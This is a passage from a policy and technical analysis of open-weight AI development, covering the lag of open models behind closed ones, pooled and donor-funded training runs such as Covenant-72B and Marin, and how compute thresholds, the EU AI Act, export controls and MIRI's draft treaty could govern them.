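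Hobbyists trail the frontier by more than any of these figures, because they can't run K3 or GLM-5.3 at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A hobbyist in late 2026 may therefore have a model about as good as the best of late 2025, at least on benchmarks.

### What a steady gap can show

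The general gap between open and closed models has changed little, from three months and 7 points in Epoch's first estimate to four months and 8 points in its second. The second estimate's error range, 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier figure. Closed models improved a lot over this period, so open models must have improved at a similar pace.

Copying closed models would produce this pattern even without a self-improvement loop among open developers. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month and open developers reproduce each advance four months later. The gap is 8 points. If closed models speed up to 4 points a month, open models will reach the same rate four months later, and the gap will have grown to 16 points. The delay is still four months, and all of the acceleration in open models came from the closed labs.

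An independent loop would match the closed labs' pace for years only by coincidence, so a steady delay suggests that something connects the two groups. Possible links include training on closed models' output, published research, staff who change employers, and better chips, which help everybody. The delay can't establish how much each contributes, or whether closed labs also depend on open research.

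The efficiency of open models is slightly better evidence that their developers add something of their own. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, although it labels the second figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Moonshot's own research and public methods such as Muon probably both helped. Some of the saving may also have come from Claude's output, if Anthropic's accusations are right.

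The gap measures the progress of companies like Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. If every hobbyist and academic stopped work, these companies would lose some ideas and free testing, but nobody knows whether they would fall further behind. The gap also shrinks as soon as a company releases a strong model and grows if the company keeps its next one private, even if nobody outside the company has become better or worse at improving models.

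A long pause in releases by the large companies would be a much better test of the community. If those companies published nothing for a year and other people's derivatives kept improving on hidden tests, the improvement would have to come from something other than new company models. No such pause has happened. K2.6, K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 all came out within about six months of one another.

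Researchers could run a smaller version of the test on old models. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 and has since moved on to other models. Researchers could take the most promising derivative from each quarter since that release and test them all on the same new questions. If the scores were still rising after two years, the community would have kept improving the model without Meta's help. The researchers would also need to know which derivatives were trained on newer models' outputs, because a 2026 fine-tune of Llama trained on Kimi K3's answers would owe its gains to Moonshot.

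## Whether volunteers and donors can supply the computing power

If Moonshot, Alibaba and the other large companies stopped publishing weights, the open community would eventually have to pretrain its own base models to keep improving its models. Low-compute changes to old models stop producing improvements after a while, because gains from repeated merging level off and distillation requires a better teacher model. Pretraining a base model takes far more computing power than any hobbyist owns.

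Outsiders can get that much computing power mainly by pooling many owners' machines over the internet or by having a donor pay for a cluster. Public supercomputers are a possible third source. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on pretraining a model with about a trillion parameters on shared European machines.

### Why home connections are too slow

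The usual way to spread training over many machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. At every step, each machine calculates how its copy's weights should change. The machines then average those changes before starting the next step, so the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre, a whole step can take less than a second.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the same method would take to train DeepSeek-V3 at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. Sending and receiving 32 bits for each of the model's 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 such exchanges, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

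### Exchanging less

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer. One round has four steps:

1. Every machine starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Machine r trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps and ends with weights θᵣ.
3. It calculates how far its weights have moved, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The machines exchange these differences, and each applies the average to θ.

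With R machines, the simplest version of the last step is

θ_new = θ − α · (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R) / R

where α sets the size of the combined change. If a weight starts at 10 and three machines move it to 10.6, 10.3 and 9.9, then with α = 1 they all continue from 10.27.

This differs from ordinary training because each machine runs H steps without updates from the others. But according to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in quality with up to 500 local steps per exchange. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, exchanging every 500 steps would cut 5,000 years to about ten.

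Compression saves more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest pooled run so far, which used a compression method called SparseLoCo. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every change, a 146-fold saving. Each machine stores what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Covenant's machines exchanged updates every 30 steps, which brings the total saving to about 4,400-fold. With that saving, DeepSeek-V3 would need just over a year of communication.

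Adding machines also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one DiLoCo machine to eight hurt the model as much as dividing its training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same damage, using 20 machines would divide effective compute by 1.8, and using 10,000 would divide it by 6. The figure for 10,000 machines is a long extrapolation, and newer methods may do better. In *SPICE* (2026), sending fewer numbers to more partners produced better models than sending more numbers to fewer partners, and quality fell less as the number of copies grew.

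### Splitting one model across many machines

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre GPUs. To use gaming cards, a project has to split the model between participants.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided the layers of Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters, into seven stages and gave each contributor's graphics card one stage. Each batch of text passes through the stages in order, and the corrections pass back in reverse. Uncompressed, this traffic would be hundreds of megabits for each small batch, so Agora compresses it about a hundredfold. Several cards hold copies of each stage, so the software can send work around any card that drops out. Over 40 days, contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

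Splitting a model into stages on different computers becomes more practical as the model grows. Doubling its width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation, so the computers spend a smaller share of their time waiting on a slow connection. Another approach suits mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into "experts" and use only a few for each token. TAO Daily's *Chutes (SN64) Releases Parallax, a New Blueprint for Decentralized MoE Training* describes Parallax, a method that gives different experts to different participants. Its developers tested it on 20-billion-parameter models and ran a 176-billion-parameter version only to show that it was feasible.

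Agora works, but it ran on little computing power. Its network processed about 170,000 tokens per second at 63% of the efficiency of a data-centre baseline. By those figures, about 26 H100s in one room could have matched that speed, although 330 machines took part.

Agora's developers also intend to prevent any participant from ever holding the complete weights, so that contributors can keep the value of the model they trained. This might attract more hardware. But open-source researchers could not build on the model, because nobody could download it to fine-tune or merge it.

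### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts takes more GPU time than updating its weights, and the machines that generate them don't have to communicate with one another. They send back text, which is tiny compared with a set of weight changes. They can work from weights that are two to five updates old, so no machine has to wait for a slow download.

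Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts used to improve Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Epoch AI reports that these machines supplied four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. The model's weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so downloading them at 500 megabits per second takes about 17 minutes. That delay is tolerable if the machine then works alone for a while.

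So volunteers could do most of the computing in this stage of training. But INTELLECT-2 started from a model that a large company had pretrained, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

### The largest pooled runs

One can estimate a run's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four to work out the corrections. Covenant-72B had 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The same rule gives the other totals here:

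| Run | Contributors | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved, up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Approved | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone, mostly consumer GPUs | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | n/a |

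MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, so the two earlier models had learned little of what it tests. Covenant-72B did slightly better than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Lidin and colleagues had no reason to trust their contributors. Their software, Gauntlet, measured how much each submitted update improved the model's predictions on a sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other text, which exposed people who copied someone else's update. On average, 24.4 groups submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them. This is a much better way to select contributions than a public leaderboard,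 because contributors earn nothing by copying or idling.

The contributors had data-centre hardware, not hobbyist machines. An average of 16.9 groups with eight B200s each makes 135 GPUs. Their connections must also have been fast. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 groups, every participant had to download nearly 40 gigabytes a round. Communication took an average of only 70 seconds a round, which requires more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second, which fits their timings only if it applies to each GPU separately. The home machines behind Pluralis-8B, and small volunteer projects such as CrowdGPT, are at the low end of the range of computing power.

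Covenant's contributors earned tokens on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. A month after announcing the model, its developer left Bittensor and accused one of the network's founders of controlling it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that other participants restarted the training network from its public code. The restart is some evidence that pooled training can continue without a particular owner. It is less clear from later events whether it can continue without people as skilled as the original developers.

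### Epoch's forecast and the year since

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch calculated that pooled training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

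That is about right. The gap would shrink 4-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold gap would close in 5.0 years and a 2,000-fold gap in 5.5. The growth rate is a bigger source of error. Epoch derives it from a 600,000-fold increase, which works out to 20-fold a year if it took four and a half years but only 14-fold if it took five. At 14-fold a year, catching up would take more than six and a half years.

Epoch doubted that the trend would last, and looked for precedents to see how large a pooled network could become. The biggest volunteer project was Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers. At its peak speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 100 days, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4 and 44 times Covenant-72B's total.

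The other precedent was Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison shows how much strangers will invest when a network pays them, but not how much spare hardware is available for AI, because mining machines can't train neural networks.

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) argued that pooled training could outgrow any company's. Long, who works at Pluralis, the developer of Agora, cited Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. But AI hardware costs much more per watt than mining hardware, so comparing electricity instead of money makes Bitcoin look about 17 times larger. Long conceded that volunteers alone had never come close to matching a large company's computing power. At its peak, Folding@home had about a hundredth of the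 computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024.

From these precedents, Epoch concluded that pooled runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their rapid growth might therefore last three to six years. That duration doesn't follow from those limits. At 20-fold a year, pooled runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Frontier runs would grow 8-fold and 97-fold over the same periods, so pooled training would reach its limit while still 165 times behind in the first case and 20 times behind in the second. Epoch therefore has a stronger case than its article makes for its main conclusion, that pooled training won't catch up this decade.

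Epoch's starting speed may also have been too high. Epoch put the effective speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

Pooled training has fallen well short of the trend so far in 2026. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience 40B would have meant a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B, which was already training when Epoch published its forecast, used less than a tenth of that, and no larger pooled run seems to have finished since. BlockEden.xyz reported that the network that had hosted Covenant-72B announced a trillion-parameter run for May. In June the network began a contest to improve an 8.6-billion-parameter model. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes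 the next model the network plans to train, which has 110 billion parameters but uses only 7.3 billion for each token. Contributors would have to train it on almost 11 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute. Epoch's forecast needed the compute used in pooled training to keep multiplying, and it has roughly stood still. However, one slow year doesn't disprove a five-year trend, especially when a single project can set the record.

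### What a donor can do

Marin is an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. Open Athena, a nonprofit, now employs Marin's ten full-time staff. They publish their code, data, experiments and failures as they go, so their models are fully open.

Marin's largest model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. A charitable foundation run by Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, paid for the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in July, began training in August and expected to finish pretraining on 1 December. It finished on 5 November, after training on 18 trillion tokens, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

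The run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only active parameters. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for slightly more text. One gift therefore provided more than five times the compute of the largest pooled run. The gift-funded run used a little under half the compute Epoch estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and about 4% of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5.

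This much compute would cost little by the industry's standards, roughly $6–8 million at the prices that the start-up Magic quotes for its own training runs in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). That is about 0.2% of what Moonshot raised in July. Experiments and salaries would add to the cost, but many governments, universities and rich individuals could still afford such a run, whereas a pooled network has to recruit and keep hundreds of participants.

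A single cluster is also easier to use. Marin had earlier trained a 32-billion-parameter model on spare Google chips that other users could reclaim at any time. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one full-time employee couldn't keep that run going on "cobbled-together infrastructure", and the team had to move to a more stable set of chips. In the new run, the software recovered from hardware failures by itself, and Hall found the process almost boring.

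Marin's experience with a smaller model suggests that a model needs much more work after pretraining before it is useful. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer blames part of the difficulty on a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning. More GPUs alone wouldn't fix this shortage, and other developers buy such data from brokers.

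Marin is also a loose fit for the idea of a loop without an owner, because it has an employer, a cloud provider and a donor whose company sells the chips. The Huang grant supports its computing for a year. If no grant follows, the published weights and recipes will remain, but nobody will have the cluster to train a successor model.

### Experiments on scattered machines

A better training recipe can make up for missing hardware. Magic reports that it used about 50 times less training compute than the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and matched it at predicting new text. That training run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3 and a third as much as Covenant-72B. A pooled network has therefore already assembled enough computing power to train a strong 2026 base model, if it had a recipe as good as Magic's. Marin has publicly shown a smaller improvement. Snowball's base model beat the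 project's older 32-billion-parameter model on the older model's own set of tests, with a tenth of the training compute.

Finding training recipes takes experiments, and scattered machines are much better suited to experiments than to one large run. A small model fits on one GPU, trains without communicating with other machines, and produces a result that takes a moment to send. If the owner switches the machine off, only that experiment is lost.

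*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin's team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to choose the data mix for its main run. The team also trained a series of four models, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, to predict how the large model would behave. According to Huxiu, that series took about 1% as much compute as the main run. That is about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly what the volunteers contributed to Pluralis-8B. The largest models in the series wouldn't fit on a gaming graphics card, but most of the data experiments probably would.

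The value of small training runs depends on whether they predict the results of large ones, which is also the central question in the dispute over compute bottlenecks. Hall reports encouraging evidence that Marin's scaling laws predict, to within 0.2%, the performance of models trained with 300 times as much compute. But predicting how one recipe will scale is easier than telling which of two recipes will be better at large scale. For example, Gundlach and colleagues' small tests would have undervalued the transformer.

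Some problems also appear only on the real hardware. Dial describes an error in a calculation split across GPUs. The error occurred about once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten. The team found it by using the cluster heavily for a month before the launch. Separate experiments on home machines would not have revealed it, however many were run.

The contest that began in June was something between separate experiments and one shared run. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, each contributor downloaded the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result. A submission replaced the champion only if it predicted a fresh sample of text better by a set margin, at a significance level of 0.001. In 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, compared with about two expected by chance.

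The best model was the 191st champion, so its lineage was several times longer than any that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face. It scored 75.3% on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. The machines never had to synchronise, so slow connections hardly mattered. But the contest discarded the work behind nine in ten submissions, which DiLoCo would have averaged into the model.

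The score is hard to interpret, though, because Dendrite Holdings doesn't state how much compute the contributors used, what weights they started from, or whether anyone checked their training data for benchmark questions. Another model with the same type of architecture scored 49.6%, and if the contest started from that one, somebody else had already done much of the pretraining. Contributors could also have trained on text from stronger models. So although the contest is good evidence that strangers can build on each other's improvements many times in a row, it is weak evidence that they can replace a company's pretraining.

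Volunteers could run thousands of small experiments, while a group with a donated cluster tests the best results at larger sizes and trains the next base model. Part of this already happens. Moonshot has used Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, and Marin has now trained its fully open 535-billion-parameter base model with a variant of it. For this process to become recursive, Marin's models would also have to help find the next improvement, and agents built on Snowball would start well behind those that already run on Kimi K3.

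## Governing the inputs: chips, base models and access to closed models

Governments and companies can intervene in an exchange's supplies even when it has no owner and they can't find anyone in charge. Its contributors need chips, which a handful of companies make, and base models, which few organisations can afford to pretrain. Many also rent closed models from frontier labs, which can refuse to serve them.

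### Compute thresholds

Chips are the easiest input to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty points out. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but has changed the rules several times.

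Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers to regulate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the two compute thresholds that apply under the EU's AI Act. A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, which is the lower threshold. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

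The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption does not apply to such models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also place a smaller model in this category if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

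California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it hardly affects volunteers.

No volunteer or donated run has come close to either threshold. Marin's largest model took a quarter of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that 10²⁵ figure. The EU threshold also reflects the technology of 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and EU governments had asked it to.

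It isn't clear whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. Frontier labs use more compute every year, which is a reason to raise it so that it covers only the most advanced models. But better training methods also make small runs more powerful, which is a reason to lower it. Magic trained a strong base model with about a sixtieth of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### One developer and one run

A compute threshold works best when one company plans one large training run. The company has to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so it knows before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold. A regulator then knows whom to question and can question them before the model exists.

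A pooled run has no such plan if contributors join and leave as they like. The Commission's guidelines partly address this: when different people develop a model for a collaborative, the provider is usually the coordinator, or sometimes the collaborative itself. That rule would probably have worked for Covenant-72B, which had a named developer with staff. It would work less well for the participants who restarted the training network from public code after that developer left.

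The rules on what to count also fit a company better than an exchange:

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training weights that the developer later merged or built on | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Research that helps only through lessons people learn | No |

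A community that shares its datasets and methods can therefore put a lot of computing into a model without adding to the model's official total. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The rule on research is harder to apply to projects such as autoresearch, where agents run the experiments and learn the lessons. The guidelines mention only lessons that humans learn, and don't explain what to do when an agent finds a better recipe and uses it directly.

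### Tracking chips when training is spread out

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several data centres, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. They note that no project was fully decentralised by mid-2025, although some aimed to be.

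Distributed training shouldn't trouble regulators much. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread training across many sites. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and could share that information with one another.

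This argument is strongest at the frontier. Marin's largest run needed only 768 GPUs, and far more than a dozen organisations can obtain that many. According to the article, reinforcement learning also needs less communication between chips, which could make large, easily visible facilities less necessary.

Decentralised training would be harder to oversee. Kryś and colleagues worry that developers could divide a run between suppliers so that no supplier sees its full size. They also worry that a run would be hard to stop. Governments can order a data centre to switch off, but a network whose members coordinate directly with one another has no obvious person to order, and it can keep running after losing some machines.

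They propose better identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads, and mechanisms built into chips, but describe work on these measures as preliminary and too slow. They also suggest that export controls could cover memory speed and the networking equipment that links chips within a machine. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences, especially since such training could also spread power more widely and let people train on private data without handing it over.

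So far, the evidence suggests that action on large pooled training runs can wait. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change where computing happens but not how much of it a model needs, and pooled training has hardly advanced in 2026. But open contributors do much of their most useful work in small experiments on separate machines. None of these measures would detect even thousands of such experiments, because each is far too small to attract attention.

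### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also covers small experiments. Written for MIRI, it drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

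These limits are much lower than those in current law:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | Below both levels | Below | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Below | Needs approval |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Below | Prohibited |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Below | Prohibited |
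| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk | Below | Prohibited |

The last two compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the true figure for GPT-5 could be above California's threshold.

Countries would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. MIRI estimates that such a cluster costs roughly $500,000 and compares it to what a well-funded university lab owns. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which exceeds the limit. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training compute.

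Home computers would mostly go unmonitored, and compute limits alone would still let the open community do plenty of research. Assuming chips run at half their peak speed, someone could repeat the March 2026 NanoGPT speedrun record about 30,000 times before using 10²² FLOP. The draft therefore also restricts research on decentralised training, more efficient AI chips, and training methods that greatly increase general capabilities or greatly reduce the compute they require. An international body would decide which work to monitor and which to ban. Countries could not carry out, assist or share banned research, or let anyone within their borders do so.

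DiLoCo would clearly fall into a restricted area, and Muon might. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal, and people could keep using existing models. As a last resort, countries could take limited cyber or military action against a project trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, cause losses for industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets during inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and think the current path is more dangerous. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that open research is the best protection against a few powerful companies, has little reason to agree.

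A ban on research would also be harder to enforce than limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because a training method can fit in a few lines of code. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and national agencies to find forbidden research. It cites the American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment someone produces it. But nuclear weapons researchers mostly worked for governments, whereas many people with an ordinary graphics card can test a training method. A ban could still have a large effect by stopping open publication, even if some private work continued, because an exchange depends on people sharing what they find.

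Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. Magic's run would have needed approval but would not have been prohibited. The treaty body could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, and the research restrictions are meant to slow that improvement. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. MIRI replies that it can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss, and proposes starting with information sharing and joint tests of verification methods.

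### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most open contributors modify existing base models rather than pretrain their own. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

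That threshold is very high. A third of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 is four times what Covenant-72B used. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do usually have to document only their own changes, but anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to cross the threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

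Suppose ten people work in turn on a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Each downloads the latest version, trains it further with 5% as much compute as the original run, and publishes the result.

| Contributor | Share of the original compute | Share of the compute behind the version received | Total added so far | Model's cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5.0% | 5% | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
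| 6th | 5% | 4.0% | 30% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 7th | 5% | 3.8% | 35% | 1.08 × 10²⁵ |
| 10th | 5% | 3.4% | 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The test applies to each modification separately. No contributor uses close to a third of the compute that trained either the original model or the version they received. Yet together the contributors add half of the original compute, and a company that did the same work alone would become the provider.

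The total also passes 10²⁵ FLOP with the sixth contribution, because the compute used to produce inherited weights counts. Under the Act, the model would then be presumed to pose systemic risk, but the resulting duties apply to a provider, and none of the ten meets the rough test for being one. The original developer is responsible for the original model, which was below the threshold. The guidelines don't cover this case.

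The European Commission would have some room to act, because the one-third figure is only indicative, the guidelines are not legally binding, and officials assess each case individually. If the ten had organised themselves as a project, its coordinator might be the provider. A single company that divided its own work into ten steps would have a weak case for counting them separately, since the Commission regards all of a provider's versions from one pretraining run as the same model. The difficult case is ten strangers who had no agreement to work together.

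Such a chain is unlikely for now. Each of the ten would need 4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as was used to train Covenant-72B, so they would probably be companies. The guidelines describe the test as mainly forward-looking, and the Commission could later add up the compute along a lineage, but it would first need reliable records of which model came from which.

Modifications that use little compute are the more immediate gap. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that a compute test may miss changes that substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks without extensive training. The s1 experiment, for example, roughly doubled a model's maths score with about 10¹⁹ FLOP of fine-tuning. Even for the smallest model that normally counts as general-purpose, a third of the training compute is nearly 3,000 times that amount. Harness changes and simple merges use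 almost no training compute, so no version of the one-third rule would cover them.

### Releasing and withholding base models

The organisation that pretrains a base model decides who gets it. It can publish the weights at once, keep them private and sell access, or release the model in stages. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest only in November, after watching how people used the smaller ones. A company can also publish a reduced version, as Alibaba did when it left image processing out of the public Qwen3.8-Max. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 outright bans publishing weights.

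Staging helps because the developer can still change its mind before the last step. After that, it can't recall the model. Weights are ordinary files that work without an internet connection, so the developer can't see who is running a copy or switch it off. Even Kimi K3 fits on a single two-terabyte drive when compressed. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but anyone who has downloaded the model can upload it elsewhere, and its derivatives contain much of the same material. The developer can change the licence for future versions or sue people who break the current one, but neither removes the copies people have already downloaded.

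Fine-tuning can also remove the safety training a developer gave the model before release. The Commission's power to restrict access is therefore strongest for a model on a company's servers. The Commission can make a widely copied open model harder to download, but it can't recall existing copies.

Withholding the next base model would affect the exchange more than trying to recall the last one, because volunteers and donors can't yet match the large companies' pretraining.

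Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so the Chinese government has more control over their supply than any other government. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

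This treatment is fairly generous to open source and reflects the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. But if the final rules require even a simplified licence before a company publishes a powerful model, officials could delay or refuse a release that the company could previously have approved itself. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

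American politicians worry about Chinese open-weight models entering the United States. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

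These recommendations are not binding, and they concern where companies use the models, so hobbyists and academics could go on modifying them. A ban would also have to specify whether American models built from Chinese ones count as Chinese. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 were built this way. Building up American open models would reduce dependence on Chinese companies, which people worried mainly about Chinese influence would welcome. But it would also give the exchange more base models to work with, so people worried about an uncontrolled loop might not support it.

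### Limits on using closed models

Frontier labs can withdraw a closed model at any time because it never leaves their servers. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms also bar customers from using their models to develop competing ones. But these terms bind only the people who accept them, and a hobbyist who downloads a public dataset of Claude's answers may never have agreed to Anthropic's.

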